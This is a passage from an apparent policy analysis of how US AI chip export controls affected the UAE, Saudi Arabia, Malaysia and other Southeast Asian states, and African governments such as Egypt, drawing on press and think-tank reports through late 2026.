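The Gulf monarchies should be among the easiest outside states to bring into an agreement by withholding chips. They want to build very large data centres, have the money, land and energy for them, and depend on the United States for defence. If withholding chips could not win concessions from them, it probably could not win them from any state. Success with them is weaker evidence that the approach works elsewhere, because few other outside states want so many chips or have such close ties to Washington.

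### G42's break with China

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, so an American demand on the company is close to a demand on the state. In October 2023, Washington began requiring licences for advanced chip sales to the Gulf. Until then, G42 could buy American chips while working with Huawei. The Biden administration also called G42 a security risk, and by early December the company had publicly renounced its Chinese links, according to The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America’s Next AI Security Test*.

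In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat. Under the terms described in *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, a 2026 comment on Gulf AI strategy, G42 had to end its partnerships with Huawei and other Chinese technology firms, and the American and Emirati governments received assurances about security. In exchange, G42 gained access to advanced Nvidia chips and OpenAI's models.

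The chips arrived slowly. Microsoft later said that under Biden-era licences it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, a chip from 2020, in the Emirates. Fifteen months of licence requirements had led one company to change its partners, but the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that American officials never reached the wider agreement they also wanted with the Emirati government.

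It is also hard to know how complete G42's break was. The Washington Institute argues that diplomatic assurances aren't enough and that G42's operations, ownership and partnerships need independent checks. BIS, which keeps an export control officer in the Emirates, calls the country a regional leader in controlling strategic trade. But BIS wrote this to justify loosening its own rules, and it was describing Emirati controls in general, not auditing G42.

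### The campus agreement and the chips that followed

In May 2025 President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus as part of a new framework between the two governments, with G42 leading a group of mostly American partners. The first phase includes Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank.

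Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. In return, the Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The Biden administration had tried and failed to get such an agreement between governments.

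Trump dropped the diffusion rule on the day he landed in Riyadh, as Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) points out. That spared the Gulf states a future cap, but they still needed licences under the 2023 controls, so Washington could refuse them chips while it negotiated.

Actual licences were smaller than the headline figure. Microsoft said it received permission in September 2025 to ship the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s. On 19 November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state AI company, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Counting each GB300 as one processor, 35,000 of them equal about 120,000 advanced GPUs on the diffusion rule's measure. That rule, which Trump had abandoned, would have allowed an approved company 100,000 by the end of 2025, so G42's licence was only slightly more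 generous.

Construction has also been slow. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, 4 per cent of the planned campus, as due that year. The Washington Institute wrote in November that the most advanced American chips were now arriving in the Gulf.

### Access without a licence, until April 2027

On 10 July 2026 BIS went much further. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who can now receive AI chips in the country without a licence:

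- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Other companies still need licences, but they can ask to join the list. The Commerce Department has 30 days to decide on each request. BIS also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm.

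The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. If they have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply to keep the approval. G42, which was founded to give the Emirates its own AI industry, may have to become partly or wholly American to keep its supply of chips. Five days after the rule took effect, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors.

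This is a heavier obligation than removing Huawei equipment. G42 is also less able to refuse it than it was in 2023, because it has given up its Chinese partners and built its plans around Nvidia. Other governments considering a similar bargain might reasonably ask what Washington will want once they have done the same.

### Saudi Arabia kept Huawei

Saudi Arabia has faced the same licence requirement since 2023 but has conceded less. Its Public Investment Fund owns Humain, which has signed $23 billion of partnerships with Amazon's cloud business, AMD, Nvidia, Cisco and Qualcomm, according to TechRound. Humain plans to build 500 megawatts of data centres with Nvidia over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips, according to *Sovereign AI GCC*, an article by the software vendor Usetech. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, reported in June 2026 that Humain had also secured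 up to $1.2 billion in financing for as much as 250 megawatts.

Humain has reportedly promised not to buy Huawei equipment. The promise covers only Humain, which was founded in 2025 and had no old Chinese systems to remove. Huawei still supplies the 5G network of STC, the main Saudi telecom operator, although Washington has pressed Riyadh about Huawei since 2019. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* notes that Saudi Arabia has so far avoided the kind of separation Microsoft required of G42, and suggests that the size of the Saudi relationship may make such a demand politically difficult.

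The Gulf states also still use Chinese cloud services and models. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) describes data centres and telecom networks that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have built across Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Qatar and Bahrain over nearly a decade, as well as Chinese involvement in NEOM, the new city being built in north-west Saudi Arabia. In early 2025 the head of Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, said that DeepSeek's model was making a big difference to its operations.

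Most of this began before the chip controls, so they did not cause it. China is also one of the Gulf's biggest customers. Trade between the two reached $257 billion in 2024, according to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence institute. A complete break with China would cost Saudi Arabia far more than replacing some network equipment.

Working with both American and Chinese companies suits the Saudi government, which wants to hedge, but American critics see a security problem. The Washington Institute warns that China could gain access to American technology through a contractor, a cloud customer or connected equipment without acquiring a restricted chip. It thinks Saudi Arabia will find it harder to prove that its data centres are safe while it works with both.

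### What came of Huawei's offers

Huawei tried to sell AI chips to both states in 2025. Bloomberg reported in July that Huawei had offered them only a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips. Huawei also proposed to let customers use its larger CloudMatrix system remotely. It had not secured a sale by the time of the report.

There is still no sign of a large sale of Huawei chips to a Gulf state. Huawei says it has supplied very small quantities to a few unnamed countries, which could include a Gulf state, but not as a major customer.

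Huawei's offers were too small to compete with American ones. A 910B has roughly a third of the processing power of an H100, so even 5,000 of them would have equalled only about 1,600 H100s. The November 2025 licence for G42 was about 75 times larger. A Gulf company that accepted Huawei's chips could also have lost its chance of an American licence. *R* was therefore low and *P* was high in the inequality, so under the model both states would be expected to prefer the American deal.

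### Threat, offer or security ties?

The Emirati concessions and the American offers came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

| Date | American action | Emirati action |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Requires licences for advanced chips | |
| December 2023 | | G42 publicly renounces its Chinese links |
| April 2024 | Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in G42 | G42 accepts terms on Chinese partners and security |
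| May 2025 | Offers large chip supplies for the Abu Dhabi campus | The government agrees to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centres |
| November 2025 | Authorises up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 | G42 must meet security and reporting requirements |
| July 2026 | Removes licences for approved buyers | The government reaffirms its investment promises, after helping the US in its war with Iran |

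The first two rows are the best evidence that refusal mattered. G42 kept both American chips and Chinese partners while it could, then chose between them within about two months of the new licence requirement. But by then it may also have been hoping for an American investor, and Microsoft invested only four months later. The threat of refusal probably made G42 choose, and the prospect of a partnership gave it a reason to choose the American side.

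The threat of withholding chips was not enough to bring the Emirati government into an agreement. It faced the same licence requirement under Biden and Trump, but reached a framework agreement only in May 2025, when Washington offered far more chips. The change of administration may also help explain the agreement, because Trump was more willing than Biden to bargain with individual governments.

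Saudi Arabia faced the same threat and received an identical authorisation in November 2025 without removing Huawei from its networks. Each state's concessions seem to have depended on what Washington asked for. The two states differ in too many other ways for this to be a clean test, but the comparison suggests that a licence requirement gives the government imposing it bargaining power without determining how that government will use it.

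Security ties best explain the latest step, the loosening of American export controls on the Emirates in July 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives military cooperation as the main reason, citing the country's status as a major defence partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The alliance alone had not been enough to make G42 leave its Chinese partners, since the Emirates had hosted American troops long before the company did so. A country in Africa or Southeast Asia without such ties could match the Emirati terms on Chinese technology and still have no comparable military cooperation to offer.

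Private interests may have mattered too. MGX had made its $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision to favour MGX and called for the commerce secretary to testify, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The sequence does not prove that the investment influenced the rule, but it gives other governments a reason to doubt that meeting the published conditions would get them the same treatment.

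### Did hedging raise the price?

Some analysts think the Gulf states did well because they had dealt with both the United States and China. The Atlantic Council compares their hedging to India's non-alignment in the Cold War and describes it as a way to create room for manoeuvre between Washington and Beijing. On this view, G42's Huawei equipment gave the company something to give up in a negotiation, and Washington would have had less reason to court a company with no Chinese partners. The Week likewise presents American chip sales as a response to China's long presence in the region.

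China had no offer comparable in size to the American one. Washington could have beaten an offer of a few thousand old Ascend chips with far fewer than 35,000 GB300s. Hedging by the Gulf states could still have led Washington to offer more if American officials feared what Huawei might sell in a few years, or what Chinese companies already did in Gulf networks and clouds. But hedging seems unlikely to explain most of the 500,000 chips a year in the preliminary agreement.

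The Gulf states had other things to offer. BIS values Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, and the Emirati government promised to match its spending at home with investment in American AI infrastructure. The Gulf also has power and land for data centres, both of which American companies are short of. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* reports that Silicon Valley is considering moving some of its computing abroad and that both states want to host it. Most of the chips in the preliminary agreement were for American companies, so counting them all as a concession to the Emirates overstates what the country gained.

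The two states may have bargained badly. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* points out that they compete to build similar infrastructure instead of buying together, though they sometimes coordinate on oil. This weakens both against their suppliers. Their rivalry also gives Washington some of the leverage that they get from its rivalry with Beijing.

Carnegie saw two risks for Washington. It could sell chips, a strategic technology, for minor concessions, or it could lose customers to China by asking too much of governments that valued AI less than Silicon Valley did. The Gulf states valued AI very highly, so their response is poor evidence about the second risk.

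### The war made alignment more expensive

After American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Iran said it had targeted cloud facilities because they supported military operations. In April its armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map of the site.

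Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for making investment in the data centres a "loyalty test" and then using them for military purposes. That is a critic's account, and the Gulf states wanted the data centres for their own reasons. But the attacks showed that accepting an American offer can bring dangers that aren't in the contract, so *C* in the inequality was higher than it had looked in 2025.

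The Emirates responded by keeping its supplier and changing the project's design. Four people familiar with the project told Reuters that it will probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus. Officials are also considering air defences and may put some facilities underground or inside mountains. G42 said work was going ahead as planned. Nvidia said in October that its plans for the region had not changed (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*).

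CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* predicts that the Gulf states will seek more autonomy without breaking with Washington. Some of this was already under way. MGX has invested in France's Mistral as well as Stargate, and the Emirates has committed at least $35 billion to French data centres. The Emirates is hedging between American and European suppliers, which reduces its dependence on Washington without turning to China, but the European data centres will still need American chips.

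The Gulf's dependence on Nvidia is harder to reduce. When Jensen Huang stepped down as the company's chief executive in November 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) described the turmoil as a threat to both states' plans. Huang was back within two weeks, but neither state had another source of chips on Nvidia's scale.

### What the Emirates agreed to

The Emirates promised to prevent the diversion of American technology, limit their AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. G42 also accepted security and reporting requirements. The known terms don't limit how the country develops AI. They don't cap the size of the models it may train, require it to test models for dangerous abilities, or let foreign inspectors check how it uses its computing power for research. Belfield's proposed agency would impose all of these rules or similar ones.

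The limits on Chinese ties did not keep out Chinese models either. G42 worked on K2 Think, a reasoning model based on China's Qwen that ran on chips from the American company Cerebras. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* found no evident contractual barrier to the project. American terms have mainly concerned who owns, supplies and can access the hardware.

The American rules of November 2026 target the rerouting of chips through third countries, Chinese customers' use of rented computing power, and Chinese designers' access to foreign chip factories. The Washington Institute considers the Gulf an important test of whether the United States can enforce these rules, because data centres there will rent computing power to outside customers.

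The Emirati case is therefore good evidence that a state with strong demand for chips and few alternatives will accept limits on whom it buys from and works with. It is also evidence that such a state will sign a bilateral agreement to get chips. Washington never asked the Emirates to restrain their own AI development, so nobody knows whether they would have agreed to do so in exchange for the same chips.

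## How have Southeast Asian states responded to chip controls?

Southeast Asian governments have mostly accepted American chip controls and promised to help enforce them. Malaysia, which has a lot of data-centre investment at stake, has also considered using Huawei's chips in a state project. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia could import advanced American chips without a licence until November 2026, unlike the Gulf monarchies. Their conduct before then is evidence of how states respond to the threat of denial, but their response to denial itself is only a few weeks old.

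### Malaysia's Huawei announcement and its permit rule

On 19 May 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said Malaysia would be the first country outside China to run Huawei's Ascend servers on a national scale, with 3,000 units by 2026. BIS had warned companies against using Ascend chips six days earlier. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited the announcement as a reason to sell more American technology abroad. Within a day, Teo's office withdrew her remarks without explanation. The trade ministry then described the project as a private venture that the government had not endorsed, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

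Two months later, Malaysia introduced export controls that Washington wanted. From 14 July 2025, anyone exporting advanced American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through it, needed a permit and had to give 30 days' notice. Ten days earlier, the press had reported that the Trump administration was drafting a rule to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, because it suspected that smugglers were sending chips on to China.

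This sequence fits Drezner's argument that governments tend to concede to a threat before it is carried out. Washington did not impose the licence requirement for another sixteen months, although the permit rule may not have caused the delay. The concession was also limited, because it covered chips leaving Malaysia but did not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in a Malaysian data centre and using them from Beijing.

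### A state project worth 2 billion ringgit

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was leaning toward Huawei for a sovereign AI project costing 2 billion ringgit ($494 million). The project is meant to give the country more control over national data, according to Deccan Chronicle, which carried the story as *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Malaysia was considering Huawei's Ascend 910C chip. Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, noted that no foreign government had openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones before.

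There is no good evidence that Malaysia has either chosen Huawei for its sovereign AI cloud or ruled it out. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and Malaysia had signed nothing. Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, confirmed on 8 September that the government had announced no supplier. The trade minister's remarks on chips in November, as Reuters reported them, did not mention the project.

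Huawei could probably supply a project of this size. It was quoting about $37,000 that month for a newer Ascend card. At that price the whole budget would buy some 13,000 chips, equal to about 3 per cent of the number of 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Malaysia would get fewer, since it would also have to pay for servers, networks and power. The 910C had already sold out in China, so Huawei would have to divert chips from Chinese customers, but it might do that to win its first foreign government customer.

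Malaysia could still buy Nvidia chips without a licence when Bloomberg published its report, so denial cannot directly explain its choice of Huawei. Fear of future denial explains it better, because by then Washington had drafted a rule aimed at Malaysia and had cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models. But a government that wants control over its data might also have liked Huawei's price or its offer to build the whole system. Without seeing the rival bids, nobody outside the government can tell which of these motives led to the choice.

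### The rule of 16 November 2026

The American rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to Ang's *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (2026), reports of Jensen Huang's ties to Megaspeed appeared days before the rule. Reuters described the Commerce Department as "scrambling to show it is cracking down" after reports that it had ignored smuggling (*US to curb China's access to AI chips*, The Straits Times, 2026). BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule.

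The rule took effect on 19 November. It has three parts that matter to Southeast Asia, and they harm different companies:

| What needs a licence | Main exception | Who loses first |
|---|---|---|
| Sending advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or moving them within these countries | Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States | Local data-centre operators and other non-American ones |
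| Supplying advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China | Some online retail and social media services | Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, and their landlords |
| Making certain advanced chips for designers in China or the four Southeast Asian countries | Approved or authorised designers | Chinese and Southeast Asian chip designers |

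The second part closes the gap that let Chinese companies use chips they could not import. It applies once a data centre gives these companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used in the diffusion rule. This is about 760 of the advanced GPUs that American officials used as the unit for their 2025 caps. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading one customer across connected buildings. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, says the threshold is so low that it covers almost any AI data centre.

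A data centre that already served Chinese companies at this scale has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Operators in Singapore will also need to audit their clients' direct and indirect ownership, in case a local company is a subsidiary or shell for a Chinese parent (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*).

The third part has had less attention, but it affects any state that hopes to replace foreign chips with its own. A Malaysian company could design an AI chip and still need American approval before TSMC or Samsung made it. That requirement lowers *H*, the value of what a state could produce at home in the earlier inequality, which makes the American offer relatively more attractive. It also gives Malaysia another reason to resent depending on Washington.

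### Nvidia stops shipping and Malaysia tells its data centres to comply

The rule required licences but did not ban sales, yet sales stopped for a time. On 26 November, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) carried a report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) linked the halt to the new controls. A supplier under investigation at home has good reason to be more cautious than the law requires. The halt affected a Malaysian operator waiting for servers in the same way as a refusal, at least until Nvidia resumed shipments.

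Malaysia's government began to respond before the rule existed. On 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The next day his ministry said it was checking with customs officers whether anyone had re-exported chips, and that it was working with Singapore and the United States to curb smuggling, according to Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026).

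After Washington announced the rule, Johari told data centres to obey it. He called the chips strategic assets and said the rule would give investors "clear direction", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He was less willing to accept the accusation behind the rule. Malaysia was investigating Megaspeed's local unit but had received no evidence that tenants of its data centres had illegally re-exported chips. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, and asked for names and shipping documents.

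Johari also wanted to know what the rule meant. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) describes talks with the American embassy and trade officials about licensing and about services to third parties. The ministry promised to share the answers with all 117 approved data-centre projects.

On 24 November BIS put seven companies connected with the Megaspeed case on its trade blacklist. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that Malaysia's investment authority prepared to advise every data centre in the country not to host the blacklisted companies, lease them space or serve them. The ministry pointed out that two of the three companies BIS had listed under Malaysia were Malaysian and the third was Indonesian, but it did not dispute the blacklisting itself.

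Malaysia has cooperated substantially, in some ways going beyond its 2025 permit rule, which covered only chips in transit or leaving the country. But while it has agreed to enforce another government's export controls, it has accepted no limits on how it develops AI.

### Chinese tenants and their landlords

The remote-access controls are aimed at Chinese companies, many of which rent computing power in Southeast Asia. Garcia Herrero writes that they dominate the region's rental market. In one reported case, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ran Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre on behalf of Alibaba.

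A Malaysian data-centre landlord can lose a great deal when a Chinese tenant leaves, even though US chip controls are not aimed at the landlord. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes a property consultant in Johor who said that capital had become more selective, and that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. An anonymous former manager of a Malaysian project guessed that up to half of the capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built. Data centres that serve e-commerce and social media companies should suffer less.

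Other Malaysian operators face a different harm. A local company with no Chinese customers now needs a licence to import the same chips that Microsoft or Google can bring into Malaysia without one. Garekar calls this a two-tier system. It amounts to a limited form of denial aimed at the host country's own industry. If BIS approves most applications within weeks, the licence is a nuisance. If BIS delays them for months, as it did with the Emirates, Malaysia can have large data centres only where American companies choose to build them.

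American companies may build fewer data centres in Malaysia than planned. In November President Trump announced a plan to restrict them from building data centres overseas, to keep AI infrastructure in the United States. The details are unsettled. Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026) reports an estimate by Kenanga Research, a Malaysian firm, that about 36 per cent of American cloud companies' overseas capacity could move home, which would affect about 10 per cent of Malaysia's planned capacity. The plan would work against the November rule, which favours American operators in Malaysia. With both in force, Malaysia could lose Chinese tenants as well as American investors. Better policing of chips would not prevent this, because the restrictions depend on the tenants' nationality and the data centres' location.

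The investment figures do not yet separate these effects. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing for new Malaysian data centres was on hold by 13 November, three days before the rule, so the scandal and the expectation of controls had already made lenders cautious. Approvals had slowed even earlier. Malaysia approved 95.8 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first half of 2026, an average of about 48 billion a quarter, but only about 28 billion in the third quarter, which brought the nine-month total to 123.5 billion. Approvals vary widely between quarters, so one quarter is weak evidence of a trend, but if investment is weak in 2027, any estimate of the controls' effect will have to account for that earlier fall.

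### Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia

Singapore responded to the rule within hours. Its ministries said they were studying the details, talking to affected companies and exploring with American officials "how to facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies". They also promised to act against anyone who broke Singapore's own laws. The statement asked for an exception and did not criticise the controls.

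Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that American investigators gave it little help, despite repeated requests, with its own inquiry into possible false declarations about server purchases. A state that wanted to leave the American camp would be unlikely to complain of too little cooperation from Washington. Garekar reports that the United States has threatened broader trade or import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. Washington would be offering a bargain like the Emirati one if it also promised to drop the licence requirement for countries that police chips well.

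Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that her government was "prepared" for the rule. She said Thailand did not want to become a hub for moving American goods to China and would scrutinise data centres more closely. Indonesia was more reserved, saying it was reviewing the rule and asking its industry about the effects on operations and investment.

Indonesia had already done more than Thailand in practice. Earlier in 2026, its officials raided the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary at the FBI's request. They found unused server racks without GPUs, which suggests nobody had ever installed the chips there. None of the three governments has publicly proposed replacing American chips with Huawei's in response to the rule. But two weeks is too short to plan such a switch, and a government hoping for licences would have good reason to keep quiet about one.

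### Why AI Singapore built on Qwen

Singapore has made more use of Chinese models than of Chinese chips. AI Singapore, the state-funded national AI programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of open models for Southeast Asian languages. It built earlier versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 it released a 32-billion-parameter version built on Alibaba's Qwen3.

AI Singapore gave technical reasons for building on Alibaba's Qwen3. Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on 119 languages and dialects, so the model already handled the region's languages better than one trained mostly on English. AI Singapore then trained it further on Southeast Asian text and changed how the model splits words into pieces, which helps with scripts such as Thai and Burmese. A compressed version runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, so small companies can use it without renting a server.

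None of these reasons involves American controls. A few months earlier, AI Singapore had released a Gemma-based version of the same generation, so it added a Chinese base model without giving up American ones.

The November rule could still affect this choice indirectly. Alibaba is reportedly among the companies that used Nvidia chips in Malaysia. If Chinese developers can no longer rent chips abroad, they may train new models more slowly, which would slow improvements to the free alternative available to Singapore. Controls on Chinese tenants can therefore weaken a third country's alternative and also cost its data center owners money.

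### Hedging, bargaining or a change of bloc?

Malaysia's two policies are compatible because a government doesn't have to use a single supplier. Commercial data centres sell computing power to foreign companies, most of which want Nvidia chips, so Malaysia has to satisfy Washington for the industry to survive. The state project is for Malaysia's own data. Its users don't need the fastest chips, and the government may care more about who could switch the system off. The project's budget is only about 0.5% of the 385.7 billion ringgit in data-centre investment that Malaysia approved between 2021 and mid-2026.

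Hedging fits this pattern best. In the first nine months of 2026 the United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit, while China and Singapore invested about 38 billion each. Malaysia therefore has reason to keep both the United States and China reasonably content. A small Huawei system would give it experience with Chinese hardware in case American supplies stopped, without putting Chinese chips in the data centres that Microsoft and Google rely on.

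Another possibility is that Malaysia was using the Huawei project to bargain with Washington. Bloomberg's report appeared before Malaysia had signed a contract, when a better American offer could still have changed the outcome, and Sacks's reaction in 2025 had shown that American officials notice talk of Huawei. If so, the tactic has not visibly worked, since the next American move was a licence requirement. But the Huawei project is unlikely to have provoked that requirement, which also covers Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

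The evidence suggests that Malaysia is not moving into China's bloc. It has introduced permits for American chips, investigated a company suspected of supplying Chinese firms and advised its data centres to shut out blacklisted companies. A government aligning itself with China would be unlikely to take these steps, which all disadvantage Chinese customers to some degree. Malaysia had also signed a trade agreement with the United States less than a year before the Bloomberg report.

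The November rule makes the Huawei project more attractive and more dangerous for Malaysia. It shows that Washington can restrict chips to a country that has tried to cooperate, which strengthens the case for a second supplier. But Malaysian companies now need licences for their Nvidia chips, so American officials could easily punish a purchase of the 910C by delaying the applications, whereas in September they would have needed a legal case or a new restriction. In the inequality, *q* has fallen and *P* has risen, and the effect on Malaysia's choice depends on which change is larger.

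### What to look for in 2027

A signed contract for the state project, with a number of chips and a delivery date, would be the first real sign that Malaysia was changing supplier. Working servers would be better evidence, since an official announcement in May 2025 was withdrawn after about a day. But one system for government data would show only that Malaysia had added a supplier. There would be evidence of replacement only if commercial operators also switched to the new supplier's chips for customers who had previously used American ones.

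Chinese chips could also arrive in Johor without any change in Malaysia's preferences. If Alibaba or ByteDance loses access to rented Nvidia chips, it might install Huawei's Ascend servers in the empty data centre halls and run them itself. Malaysia's statistics would show a rise in Chinese hardware, but the buyer would be Chinese, and the host would only be renting out space and electricity. Huawei's shortage of chips makes this unlikely on a large scale in 2027.

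To show that denial caused a buyer to switch suppliers, researchers would need the history of particular orders. The clearest case would be a Malaysian or Indonesian operator with no Chinese customers that applied for an American licence, waited or was turned down, and then bought from Huawei. BIS did not add the Philippines to the list in November, so it offers a comparison, though a rough one because it is an American treaty ally. If buyers there took up Ascend chips as fast as buyers in Malaysia, price or Chinese finance would be a better explanation than the licence requirement.

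BIS will take comments on the rule until 19 January, and the deadline for data centres already serving Chinese companies falls four weeks later. After that, the share of licences that goes to operators without an American parent will matter more than either government's statements. If those operators get their chips, Malaysia's cooperation will have preserved most of its access. If they are refused and projects close without anyone ordering Ascend chips, Malaysia will have lost computing power without gaining a new supplier.

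## Why do African governments turn to Chinese suppliers?

African governments more likely turn to Chinese suppliers because Huawei has worked in their countries for years, Chinese banks may lend them the money, and no American company has made a serious offer. Washington has refused chips to very few of them, so refusals seldom explain the choice. Egypt is the hardest case to judge because it has needed American licences for advanced chips since 2023, and in August 2026 Huawei offered to build AI data centres for its government.

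### How close African states were to any limit

Egypt is the only African country among the 22 states that came under the licence requirement in 2023. Licence applications for African states under a US arms embargo face a presumption of denial. But Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco and South Africa could import Nvidia's best chips without a licence, and the November 2026 rule did not change that.

The diffusion rule would have put all four in its middle tier, along with most of the continent. Adams, in *A new technology Cold War*, warned that this would widen the technology gap between Africa and the top tier. But the rule would probably have stopped few projects. In March 2025, while its caps were still due to take effect, Cassava Technologies, a digital infrastructure group founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, agreed with Nvidia to put GPUs in its African data centres. It planned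 to start in South Africa and then expand to Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, according to NTU's *Nvidia and Zimbabwean billionaire to boost African AI capacity* (2025).

Intelligent CIO Africa's *NVIDIA and Cassava Technologies launch US$700m AI data centre rollout across Africa* reports 3,000 GPUs for South Africa, then 12,000 for the other four countries over three to four years. The total of 15,000 is less than a third of what the rule would have allowed a single middle-tier country.

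Africa also has few places to put more chips. It has nearly 18 per cent of the world's people but 0.6 per cent of its data-centre capacity, according to World Bank figures cited in Williams (2026), *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*. The continent's active data centres have a combined capacity of 360 megawatts, less than twice the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE.

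### Huawei's offer to Egypt

On 26 August 2026, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government within twelve months. Huawei offered 1,408 Ascend 950-series chips for training models and another 600 chips, either from the same series or the older 910B, for running finished models in two clusters (Stan, 2026, *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling*).

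The system would serve the military, the surveillance services and other parts of the state. Huawei's partner iFlytek, a Chinese AI company, would supply software to identify people and vehicles from national databases, as Alhurra's *Xi Visits Cairo Amid a U.S.-China AI Contest* describes.

Stan says the 2,008 chips together would do roughly the work of a few hundred top Nvidia processors. That is consistent with the published specifications, which give 2,008 Ascend 950s about the computing power of 300 Nvidia B300s. Huawei can't meet demand in China, but this order would take only about 0.1 per cent of its estimated 2026 output.

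The diffusion rule's exemption for small orders would have let Egypt buy that much computing power without a licence. The 2023 controls, which were in force, required a licence for any quantity. Although critics attacked the diffusion rule as a worldwide cap, it would have been less restrictive for a small Egyptian project.

Huawei offered Egypt the 950DT, which ranks above the 910C and is better than the chips it had offered elsewhere. In the Gulf and Southeast Asia, it had offered only its second-best chips and had not completed a sale. A completed order from Egypt would be the first confirmed export of Ascend chips.

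The US State Department responded by asking Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about a rival offer. Microsoft declined to comment and Nvidia and AMD did not respond, according to theCUBE Research's *Sovereignty just acquired a pyramid-shaped target*. On the eve of President Xi Jinping's visit to Cairo, it was still unclear whether anyone had submitted a formal American bid.

### What Egypt has signed since

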